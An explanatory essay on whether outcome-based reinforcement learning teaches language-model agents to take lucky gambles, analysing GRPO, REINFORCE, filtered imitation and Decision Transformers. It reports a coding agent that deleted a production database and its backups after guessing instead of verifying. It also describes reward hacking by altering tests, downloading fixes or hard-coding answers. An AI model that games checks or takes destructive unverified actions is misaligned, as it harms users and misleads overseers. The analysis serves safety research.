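# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning reward lucky gambles?

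## Outcome rewards, luck and the argument that training strengthens gambles

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a score, and is updated to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use the method heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes two waves of this work. The first produced models that reason their way to a single written answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The second produced agents that browse the web, use tools and debug code over many turns. In both waves, training usually scores each attempt once, at the end, and only on whether it succeeded.

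Such a score is an *outcome reward*. It is easy to compute because a program can check the final answer or run tests, and nobody has to grade the steps in between. But it rewards a success due to luck as much as one due to good judgement. Some attempts succeed because the system took a risk that happened to work, and the question is whether training on those successes makes the system more likely to take such risks again.

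### A repair, tested or untested

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) has to fix a fault in a company's booking service and deploy the fix. It has written a plausible fix, and it can either deploy it immediately or first run the tests and repair any problems they reveal. Suppose also that the service works afterward 95 times in 100 if the agent tests first and 70 times in 100 if it doesn't. These figures are invented.

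The agent's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An undecided policy might test half the time. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including every observation and action. The outcome reward is 1 if the service works at the end and 0 if it does not. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the strictest definition, in which the only part of the trajectory that affects the reward is its final token. A token is the word-sized unit of text that a model reads and writes. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) use "outcome reward" more loosely, for any single number given after the attempt ends, and contrast it with *process reward*, which gives a number for each step.

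Two trajectories can both end with a working service even if only one includes a test run. Anyone reading the logs would see the difference, but it cannot affect the reward, because the reward function takes in only the ending, and both endings earn 1. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) make the same point about mathematics, where a lucky guess counts as "mathematically identical to a rigorous proof".

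Working out which actions in a trajectory deserve credit or blame for its outcome is the problem of *credit assignment*. Common training methods handle it crudely. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several attempts at one prompt and compares their scores. In the version that *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, attempt *i* in a group of *G* receives

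$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

its own score minus the group's average (most versions also divide by the spread of the scores). Every token in the attempt then inherits that one number. If three attempts out of four succeed, each success gets +0.25, and the decision to skip the tests gets the same +0.25 as the line of code that cured the fault. The problem grows with length. Agents commonly take between ten and a hundred turns, as Zhang notes, and a single wrong command at turn three then draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

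Zhang proves that even the sign of an action's credit can be impossible to determine from the logs, and the deployment example can be adapted to show why. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of server, the log never records which kind the agent is on, and the agent happens always to test on one kind and never on the other. Every attempt succeeds. The log is equally consistent with testing working everywhere while skipping would have failed on half the servers, and with skipping working everywhere while testing would have failed on half, say by running out of time. Testing is worth half a point more than skipping in the first case and half a point less in the second. A policy that tries both actions on both kinds of server avoids this problem, though it may need many attempts. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially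 with the number of features the reward depends on, whereas with step-by-step feedback it would grow roughly with the square of that number.

### Skill, luck and what counts as a gamble

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the reward and the expected value. When the reward is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the expected value is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Testing first therefore has an expected value of 0.95 and a variance of 0.0475, while deploying untested has an expected value of 0.70 and a variance of 0.21. A *gamble* is an action whose result varies widely by chance. A *bad gamble* is one with a lower expected value than an available safer action. Deploying untested is a bad gamble because its expected value is 0.25 lower than that of testing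 first.

Skill and luck have exact definitions too. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, start from two people who buy tickets in a fair lottery. Only one of them wins, yet both choices of numbers had the same expected value, so the winner's choice does not explain the prize. Their general result splits the total reward *G* of any trajectory into three parts. Leaving out the discount that they apply to later rewards, it reads

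$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here *V* is the policy's average score from the starting situation. *A*, the *advantage*, is how much better the chosen action is, on average, than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. *B* is how much better the situation that happened to follow is than the average one after that action. Summed over the trajectory, *A* is the agent's skill and *B* is its luck. For an agent that tests half the time, *V* is 0.825, and the four possible attempts break down as follows.

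| Attempt | Policy's average | Skill | Luck | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, works | 0.825 | +0.125 | +0.05 | 1 |
| Tested, fails | 0.825 | +0.125 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Untested, works | 0.825 | −0.125 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Untested, fails | 0.825 | −0.125 | −0.70 | 0 |

The untested deployment that works is a *lucky success*, meaning that it ended well although the decision was poor given what the agent knew. The tested deployment that fails is the reverse case, a good decision that ended badly. People also tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by the information available when it was made. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) calls this *outcome bias*, a term it takes from Baron and Hershey's 1988 decision research. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated Baron and Hershey's story of a physician who decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. On a scale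 from −3 to 3, respondents rated the decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. An outcome reward likewise scores each attempt by its result, though the resulting error may or may not remain after averaging over many attempts.

Many risks are worth taking. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless defensive work by coding agents, counts further effort against a risk as waste if the evidence in the task shows that the risk is acceptable. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake on a help page and skips the two-hour test suite has probably decided well, even if such a change breaks the page one time in a thousand.

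Some undeserved rewards involve no luck. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways for a coding agent to pass a check without doing the work, such as altering the tests or downloading the published fix. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe programs that hard-code the answers to the known test cases. These shortcuts work every time, so there are no failures for training to penalize, and the remedy is a better check. An untested deployment is different because it can legitimately pass even an excellent check when the code happens to be right.

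In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 passing agent runs on a benchmark of real software faults and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". The label applies to any passing run with a low score for orderly work, so it covers more than chance successes. Forty-two of the 122 reached a correct patch by repeated attempts, which looks more like persistence, and 41 were partial fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests. The nearest match to the untested deployment is a group of 19 short runs with no verification. These were under 2% of all the passes, and some may have been reasonable choices on easy tasks.

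Such a gamble can do serious damage when it fails. In April 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* takes its headline from the agent's explanation. An agent's account of its reasons is weak evidence of its actual reasons, and one deletion cannot show what training contributed.

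### The argument

The worry about training runs in five steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. The reward depends only on how the trajectory ended.
2. Some trajectories end well because a gamble paid off.
3. Training makes what rewarded trajectories contain more likely.
4. The gamble's failures do not push back as hard as its successes push forward.
5. So training strengthens gambling.

Premise 1 is true by definition when developers use an outcome reward in the strict sense. Premise 2 requires only some chance in the environment and a policy that sometimes gambles. The unverified passes in *AgentLens* suggest that coding agents meet this second premise at a modest rate.

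*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates premise 3 with Alice, a child who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but a strong teammate scores and her side wins. A standard update makes everything Alice did in that game more likely, including her mistakes. Conversely, RL does not reinforce behaviour that never succeeds during training (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*).

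It is less clear how much "what rewarded trajectories contain" includes. A speculative post, *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, argues that training reinforces all the computation behind a success, including impulses the model never acted on. It relies on an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could game faulty tests, removed every gamed solution from its output, and trained a model on the remaining honest solutions. The resulting model still gamed tests far more often than before. If lucky successes work the same way, they might strengthen a general willingness to skip checks as well as the particular act of skipping one.

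The argument depends on premise 4. The earlier premises also apply to careful actions, since tested deployments succeed more often than untested ones and training reinforces them for it. Training favors gambling over care only if it undercounts the gambles that fail. Mesnard and colleagues, in whose example Alice learns the wrong lesson from one game, still describe the standard update as unbiased in expectation but noisy. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, as raising the probability of actions with above-average expected reward and lowering the rest. On that description, the thirty failures in every hundred untested deployments count against deploying untested, and the expected update makes the bad gamble less likely. Premise 4 therefore requires some specific reason for the undercounting. Developers might train only on the attempts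 that succeeded, a form of survivorship bias; they might sample too few attempts for the failures to show up; or the score might not reflect the damage.

The same worry arises with people when a fund manager makes a large bet, wins, and collects a bonus for what looks like talent, while managers who lost similar bets go unnoticed. *The fair reward problem* (2019) treats this as partly a problem of time. It simulates people with assigned amounts of skill and luck to find when results over periods from one day to four years can distinguish skill from luck.

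### Three readings of the conclusion

"Training strengthens gambling" could mean that the policy comes to choose gambles more often than alternatives with a higher average reward. The agent would drift towards untested deployment, which earns 0.70 on average, even though the alternative earns 0.95. Training would then have failed at its usual objective, which *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as maximising expected reward. Developers would have a good chance of noticing, because the success rate would fall.

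A weaker claim is that training makes the policy prefer the higher-variance action when two actions have the same average reward. That would make the policy *risk-seeking*; a *risk-averse* policy would prefer the lower-variance action, and a *risk-neutral* one would be indifferent. The usual objective is risk-neutral, so any preference for variance would have to come from the details of the update. A choice between actions with equal averages but different variances cannot arise with pass-or-fail rewards, because two actions with the same chance of success also have the same variance. It can arise with graded scores, such as the share of tests passed, which Srivastava and Aggarwal describe as a reward for writing programs. If one program is certain to pass 60% of the tests, and another passes all of them with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, both average 0.6, but their variances are 0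 and 0.24. A preference for the riskier program would leave the average score unchanged, so it would be harder to spot. It would also conflict with a proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which recommends that companies consider making AI systems risk-averse, as a defence in case the systems' goals turn out wrong.

The remaining possibility is that the policy comes to prefer gambles whose full harm the reward doesn't count. In a variant of the example, testing sometimes overruns a time limit, so the tested route succeeds 90 times in 100 and otherwise fails harmlessly. The untested route succeeds 92 times and corrupts the customers' bookings the other eight. Both kinds of failure score 0, so the untested route averages 0.92 against 0.90, and training that works perfectly will favour it. If each corruption counted as a loss of 10, the untested route's true value would be only 0.12. *Safe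 Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the score for a medical decision falls with every question the agent asks. The agent may learn to commit after one question because that does well enough on common cases, and its average reward can rise while it gathers less evidence.

Premise 4 means different things in these readings. A drift towards lower reward requires failures to count for too little in the update itself. With hidden costs, failures can count in full in the update and the penalty can still be much smaller than the harm done. Proof that wins and losses balance in the training arithmetic would therefore address the concern about lower reward but not the corrupted bookings.

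## Why wins and losses cancel on average when both are used

For a policy that makes a single choice and then receives its reward, a short calculation shows whether a gamble's failures push back as hard as its successes push forward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method on which the calculation rests. After each attempt, REINFORCE changes every adjustable number θ in the policy by

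$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here *a* is the action the policy took, π(*a*) is the probability it gave that action, *R* is the reward, *b* is the baseline and α is the step size. Moving θ in the direction of the last factor makes *a* more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely when the reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

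Williams proved that the average of this update is α times the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The average covers every source of chance, including luck, meaning chance that enters after the policy has acted. The result holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action just taken.

The simplest policy to work with is a *softmax* policy. It keeps one adjustable number per action, the action's *logit*, and makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit. When such a policy takes action *a*, the last factor in the update is 1 − π(*a*) for *a*'s own logit and −π(*c*) for the logit of any other action *c*. Rewarding one action thus pushes all the others down. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, *a*'s logit moves by (1 − π(*a*))*R* when the policy takes *a*, and by −π(*a*)*R* when it takes something else. If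 *r*(*a*) is the average reward of action *a*, the average push on its logit is

$$\pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a))\,r(a) \;-\; \sum_{c \neq a} \pi(c)\,\pi(a)\,r(c) \;=\; \pi(a)\Big[\,r(a) - \sum_c \pi(c)\,r(c)\Big].$$

This is the action's probability times the gap between its average reward and the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) derive the same form in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The formula uses only average rewards, so variance doesn't affect it. An action that always gives a reward of 0.5 is treated the same as one that gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise.

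### A bad gamble and an even one

If a policy chooses a safe action half the time and a gamble the other half, and these succeed 90% and 50% of the time respectively, its average reward is 0.7. The average push on the safe action's logit is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = +0.1, and the average push on the gamble's logit is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1. The table breaks down the gamble's average push.

| What happens | Chance | Push on the gamble's logit, no baseline | Push with a baseline of 0.7 |
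|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action succeeds | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Safe action fails | 0.05 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Gamble succeeds | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| Gamble fails | 0.25 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Average | | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Without a baseline, a failed gamble doesn't change the policy. The gamble still becomes less likely on average, because the safe action succeeds more often and each of its successes lowers the gamble's probability. With the baseline, a failed gamble pushes that probability down more than twice as hard as a successful one pushes it up. The average update is the same either way, but the baseline cuts the variance of the updates to about a quarter.

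In the second example, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the gamble gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both actions average 0.5, so the average update to each action's logit is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, each win still raises the gamble's logit by 0.25 and each loss lowers it by 0.25, so the policy changes randomly, with no systematic trend towards or away from the gamble.

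Exact policy-gradient training is therefore risk-neutral in the reward. Premise 4 is false for it, and the other premises do not imply that training drifts towards lower average reward or favours higher variance. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves a stronger result for softmax policies. With any constant step size and unlimited attempts, the policy converges with probability 1 to the action with the highest average reward. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average, so it does not cover the second example.

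The result extends to tasks with many steps. Williams proved a version for a single reward at the end of an episode. Mei and colleagues give a softmax formula for many-step tasks, in which the push on an action is proportional to how often the policy reaches the situation, multiplied by the action's probability and its advantage there. The advantage is the skill term in Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, and the luck terms average to zero. The luck terms still add noise, and Williams reported that the end-of-episode version was especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the policy did.

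### What the cancellation needs

For wins and losses to cancel on average, failures have to count at their full size. In the table's first column, a failure could leave the model unchanged because its reward was exactly zero. If a failed gamble scored −10, leaving it out would remove the main reason to avoid the gamble. Developers who train only on successful attempts risk removing that reason, and repeating this filtering raises further problems.

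The reward also has to include the real losses. In the earlier example, deploying without testing succeeded 92 times in 100 and corrupted customers' bookings the other eight, while testing first succeeded 90 times and failed harmlessly the other ten. If the model starts out choosing each route half the time and both kinds of failure score 0, the average push toward the untested route is +0.005. If each corruption scores −10 instead, the average push is −0.195.

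The attempts have to come from the current policy, because the formula weights each action by how often that policy takes it. But developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts. To correct for changes to the policy between updates, they multiply each term by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. They also cap that ratio, which is called *clipping*. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* tested ten updates per batch, with some very tight caps, and found no systematic bias from clipping in a forecasting task.

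*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a more extreme case, in which a coin flip decides every reward, so every success is luck. GRPO's advantages are then symmetric around zero. Clipping adds no useful learning signal, but it makes the policy more deterministic. Training on such rewards could therefore strengthen whatever habit a model already has, cautious or reckless, even though the rewards favor neither.

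The cancellation holds for the average update, so a single run needs many samples or small steps to follow it closely. Williams warned that one simple rule of this type can settle on the worse action even though its average update is always towards the better one. A run that gets lucky early can therefore settle on a gamble.

### Whether language-model methods keep it

Few developers train language models with plain REINFORCE. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out what the common alternatives maximize when rewards are pass or fail. Let *p* be the probability that the policy succeeds on a given prompt. REINFORCE maximizes *p*. Rejection sampling, which trains the policy to copy its successful attempts, approximately maximizes log *p*. GRPO, with its usual division by the spread of the scores, approximately maximizes the arcsine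 of √*p*.

Their proof starts with one attempt in a group and the number of other attempts that succeeded. That number determines the weight the attempt will get if it succeeds and the weight it will get if it fails, but gives no information about which will happen. The attempt's average contribution to the update is therefore the gradient of *p* times the difference between the two weights. As long as successes get more weight than failures, the average update points in the direction that raises *p* fastest, whatever the size of the group.

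For the 90%/50% example, where *p* is 0.7, the average pushes with large groups are as follows.

| Method | Quantity it climbs | Average push on the gamble's logit |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | *p* | −0.10 |
| Rejection sampling | log *p* | −0.14 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √*p* | −0.22 |

All three methods lower the probability of the bad gamble. Even rejection sampling does, because gambles make up half of the attempts but only 25 of every 70 successes. This result covers only a single update on fresh pass-or-fail attempts, not filtering by graded scores or reusing old successes.

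Common additions to GRPO leave the direction of its average update on a prompt unchanged. Some developers discard groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this biases the estimated advantages, and that dividing by the spread does not remove the bias. But these groups contribute nothing to GRPO's update, so discarding them only multiplies a prompt's average update by a positive number. Developers also commonly penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that an idealized GRPO with this penalty settles at a higher success probability than the starting model's. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the penalty from the reward before the division changes the objective GRPO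 maximizes.

The guarantee is weaker across prompts. Davis and Recht note that the three quantities define the same problem for a single question, but that the effect of the rescaling is hard to predict for many questions. An invented example shows how the rescaling could favor a gamble. Half of a coding agent's tasks are ordinary, and it succeeds at 70% of them with testing and 60% without. The other half have a very tight time limit, and it succeeds at 1% of them with testing and 9% without. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart, so it has to learn one habit for both. Testing is the better habit, with an overall success rate of 35.5% against 34.5%.

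If the agent starts with a 50% chance of skipping tests, REINFORCE lowers the logit for skipping by 0.0025 on average. GRPO with large groups raises it by 0.020 because it multiplies each task's update by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4.6 for the nearly hopeless tasks and 2.1 for the ordinary ones. Rejection sampling multiplies by 1/*p* and raises the logit by 0.18. An agent that could recognize the nearly hopeless tasks would learn to skip tests only there, where skipping is the better choice.

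The size of this effect depends on the tasks and the group size. In groups of eight, GRPO's push in the example shrinks almost to zero, because two-thirds of the groups on the hard tasks contain no success and so contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the reweighting on 215,608 mathematics problems, using one model's success rates. With large groups, dividing by the spread raised the share of the update that came from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. These results don't measure gambling, but they suggest that small groups reduce the distortion.

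### The weight on a rare success

GRPO's weights look alarming when successes are rare. Under pass-or-fail rewards, Mroueh's formulas give each successful attempt in a group a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{failures}}{\text{successes}}},$$

and each failed attempt minus the inverse of that. A lone success among 16 attempts gets √15, or about 3.87, whereas each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that this teaches models to guess, because the lone success may be a lucky guess and still receives the large weight.

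Each of the 15 failures in that group gets about −0.26, for a total of −3.87. If all 16 attempts were guesses, the pushes on guessing cancel exactly. If eight were guesses and eight were careful, and one guess got lucky, guessing receives a net +2.07 and care −2.07, so this group's update wrongly favours guessing. But if careful attempts succeed more often, lone careful successes are more common than lone lucky guesses, and they push equally hard towards care. The heavy weight on a lone success makes individual updates noisier without tilting their average towards guessing. The group's total push is also modest. Bay and Yearick show that its size is proportional to √(successes × failures) divided by the group size, which is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split.

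If careful reasoning on a four-option question succeeds less than a quarter of the time, a random guess is more likely to be right, so any method that increases *p* will favor guessing.

Wang and colleagues propose giving every success the same weight and scaling the failures to balance. In their tests on a small model, average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.24% with GRPO to 36.61%, with large gains on some multiple-choice tests and lower scores on two of the open-answer tests. This improvement is limited evidence about guessing. By Davis and Recht's reasoning, training with the new weights in large groups maximizes −log(1 − *p*), which also rises with *p*. The average update for each prompt still points in the same direction as before, so the gains may come from less noise or from a different balance between easy and hard prompts. A GRPO variant that only omits the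 division scored 34.23%, almost the same as GRPO.

### When one chance event scores the whole group

The pass-or-fail results assume that chance affects each attempt independently. For graded rewards, *SocialRL* (2026) finds that GRPO approaches the policy-gradient direction as groups grow, with an error proportional to one over the group size. The analysis assumes that the spread of scores settles to a constant. That assumption fails when the same chance event is used to score every attempt in the group, because the spread then depends on how the event turned out.

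*Uncalibrated Reasoning* studies such a case. A model forecasts the probability of an event, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the event has an 80% chance, and half of the group's forecasts are 80% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score 0.12 higher than the others. If it doesn't, they score 0.69 lower. On average they score 0.04 lower, so training should favor the accurate forecast. But GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, which turns the small win and the large loss into the same size, +1 and −1. The overconfident forecast now averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so GRPO reinforces it.

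Premise 4 is true here because the division magnifies the small wins far more than the large losses. In the paper's simulation, GRPO drove forecasts to the most extreme values available, and the average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.24, compared with under 0.01 for the other methods. When a language model predicted the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.29 for GRPO and at most 0.04 for the others. Removing the division fixed the problem in both experiments. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent without the division for this reason, and adds that the distortion can also flatten forecasts or shift them between outcomes.

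This particular bias doesn't affect a coding agent if each attempt runs in its own environment and is scored as a pass or a fail. It can affect the agent if all the attempts in a group encounter the same random fault and receive graded scores, and the division can similarly make rare, large losses count for too little.

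## Learning only from the attempts that went well

The simplest way to keep a gamble's failures out of training is to discard the failed attempts. In *filtered imitation*, also called training by rejection sampling, a model makes many attempts at a set of tasks, a program keeps the successful ones, and developers train a model to copy them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language-model agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), developers had the language model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with three sets of agent software, then trained another model on only the 40,820 attempts that passed every test.

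Filtering can make a large difference. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compared versions of GLM-4.6 on five benchmarks. The original averaged 0.405, the version trained on unfiltered attempts averaged 0.205, and the version trained on filtered attempts averaged 0.421.

The filtered data have survivorship bias. Every untested deployment in them worked, so anyone who used them to estimate the risk of skipping tests would put it at zero. But a model that copies these attempts doesn't estimate that risk. It learns how often to gamble, and if a gamble often fails, the data contain few examples of it to copy.

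### Pass-or-fail filtering

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out the effect of copying successful attempts perfectly. If a policy takes action *a* with probability π(*a*), and attempts with that action succeed with probability *q*(*a*), one round of filtered imitation gives the action a new probability of

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \pi(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{\sum_c \pi(c)\,q(c)}.$$

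The denominator is the policy's overall success rate, so an action's probability grows if the action succeeds more often than that and shrinks if it succeeds less often.

In the earlier example, the safe action succeeds 90% of the time and the gamble 50%. A policy that first chooses each half the time succeeds 70% of the time, so the gamble's new probability is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 36%. If developers repeat the process with fresh attempts from each new policy, the gamble's probability keeps falling.

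| Rounds of filtering | Gamble's share | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 15% | 84% |
| 5 | 5% | 88% |

Lucky passes like those in *AgentLens* do get through such a filter, but careful attempts get through at a higher rate.

Russo proves that the same holds for tasks with many steps. Copying successful attempts exactly never lowers the success rate in any situation the policy can reach. The result also covers a case that Davis and Recht's result left out, in which developers make many updates from one batch of old successes. Those updates move the policy towards π<sub>new</sub>, which is at least as good as the policy that made the attempts.

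In Russo's analysis, the method's weakness is that it may change the policy very little. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the policy chooses each equally often. One round of filtering raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. By the same formula, reducing the worse action's share from 50% to 5% would take about 147 rounds. After one or two rounds, a gamble slightly worse than the alternative would be almost as common as before.

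Russo's guarantee also compares the new policy with the one that made the attempts, which may belong to a different model, as it did for *Marathoner*. Suppose a student model gambles 10% of the time and its teacher gambles half the time, with the success rates above. If the student copies the teacher's successes perfectly, it will gamble 36% of the time, which is less often than its teacher but more often than it did before.

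Imperfect copying is another difficulty. Successful attempts contain good actions and good luck, and a policy that copies the actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it. The trained policy will therefore meet unlucky situations more often than they appear in its training data. An agent trained on successful deployments may have seen very few services that had just crashed, so it has had little practice at limiting the damage after a gamble fails. Russo's bound on how much copying errors reduce performance gets weaker as this mismatch grows. The mismatch disappears when the environment has no randomness, as when a model writes out an answer without using any tools.

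Some developers try to recover part of what the filter discards. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* checked 20 trajectories by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones as mistakes. It uses a second language model to mark each step as worth copying or not, so that the student can learn from the good steps of a failed attempt. In principle, this would also let the student learn from a careful attempt that failed through bad luck.

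Other developers filter more strictly. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four attempts at each question and favored questions on which the retained attempts agreed, because agreement is more likely to reflect sound reasoning than a "lucky guess". On a four-option question, a single random guess is right one time in four, but four random guesses are all right only one time in 256.

### Cut-offs on a graded score

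The arithmetic is reassuring only if the filter's criterion for success matches what developers care about. With graded scores, developers often define success as a score above some cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can reverse the result.

Suppose the safe action always scores 0.8, while the gamble scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. The table shows one round of filtering, starting from a policy that chooses each action half the time and so averages 0.5.

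| Which attempts survive | Safe attempts kept | Gambles kept | Gamble's new share | New average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.7 | All | 1 in 5 | 17% | 0.70 |
| Scores above 0.9 | None | 1 in 5 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Random, with a chance equal to the score | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 20% | 0.68 |

A cut-off of 0.9 keeps only the gambles that won. One round turns an undecided policy into one that always gambles, and further rounds can't undo this because no safe attempts remain to copy. Premise 4 of the argument holds here in an extreme form, because the gamble's wins count in full while its zeros are discarded, just like the safe action's 0.8.

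The last row shows Russo's method for turning a graded score into a pass or a fail. An attempt that scored 0.8 gets an 80% chance of being labelled a success. The average label then equals the average score, so the guarantee for pass-or-fail filtering also applies to the average score.

Developers still have a reason to prefer cut-offs. In a problem Russo simulated, a policy starts by choosing evenly among 100 actions. One action's scores cluster near its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their scores tend to fall near 0 or 1. The undistorted method would raise the good action's share only from 1% to 1.8% in one round. A moderately high cut-off does much better, because the good action reliably passes it and most attempts with the others don't. As the cut-off rises further, the attempts that pass increasingly come from the volatile actions that happened to score near 1, and eventually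 filtering makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the best attempts has the same flaw. The *cross-entropy method* is an optimization procedure that samples many candidates, keeps the best few and fits the next round of sampling to them. *Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on its convergence, describes a problem in which one choice always gives a reward of 1, the other gives 2 or −2 with equal chance, and the procedure keeps the best 10 of 100 samples. About 25 of the first 100 samples will get a reward of 2, so the best 10 will almost certainly all be gambles. The next round then gambles every time and gets an average reward of 0, when the safe choice would have given 1.

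A rule that keeps only programs passing every test, like the one for *Marathoner*, is also a cut-off on a graded score. Of the two programs in the earlier example, it always discards the one that is certain to pass 60% of the tests. The other has a 60% chance of passing every test, and so of being kept, and otherwise passes none. The rule measures what matters if a program that fails any test is useless, but if a program that mostly works is still useful, the rule trains the model to give it up for a chance at a perfect one.

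### Policies that take a desired return as input

Another family of methods trains on failures as well as successes, then favors the successes when the network is used. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, from 2021. Developers take a fixed log of past attempts and label each step with the *return*, the total reward the attempt collected from that step on. They train a network to predict the action from the situation and the return. They then give it the current situation and a high return, and it outputs the actions that usually went with that return in the log.

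*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that learning only from successful attempts can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance. Its simplest demonstration is a gambling task with three actions, each making up a third of the log. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One pays exactly 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the other never pays exactly 1.

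Now suppose the user requests a return of 1. Among the attempts in the log that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble that sometimes pays 1. The network reproduces those proportions, so its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

although it could have earned 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, since the proportions in a larger log would be the same.

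This is one round of filtered imitation, with success defined as earning exactly 1. The policy improved by that definition, earning exactly 1 in 83% of attempts, compared with 50% in the log. But losses of 6 and 60 would both count as misses, so the size of a loss doesn't affect what the network learns. The policy also can't improve further, because the log is fixed. If developers kept collecting new attempts and filtering them, the gamble's share would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth.

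Paster and colleagues also proved a theorem about which goals such a policy can reach every time, given unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly. Let *z* be the goal, such as a return of 1, and let *I*(τ) be the result that trajectory τ achieved. The policy reaches *z* reliably if and only if, at every step of attempts in the log,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z).$$

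The left side is the probability of the next situation given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability among attempts that reached the goal. If the two are equal, knowing that an attempt reached the goal gives no information about its luck.

The proof of the "if" direction compares the trained policy's attempts with the goal-reaching attempts in the log. Actions have the same probabilities in both, because the network learned them from those goal-reaching attempts. If the environment's responses also have the same probabilities in both, then so do whole trajectories, and the trained policy always reaches the goal, as the logged attempts did. In the other direction, if the policy always reaches the goal, then keeping only the successful attempts removes nothing, so no probabilities change.

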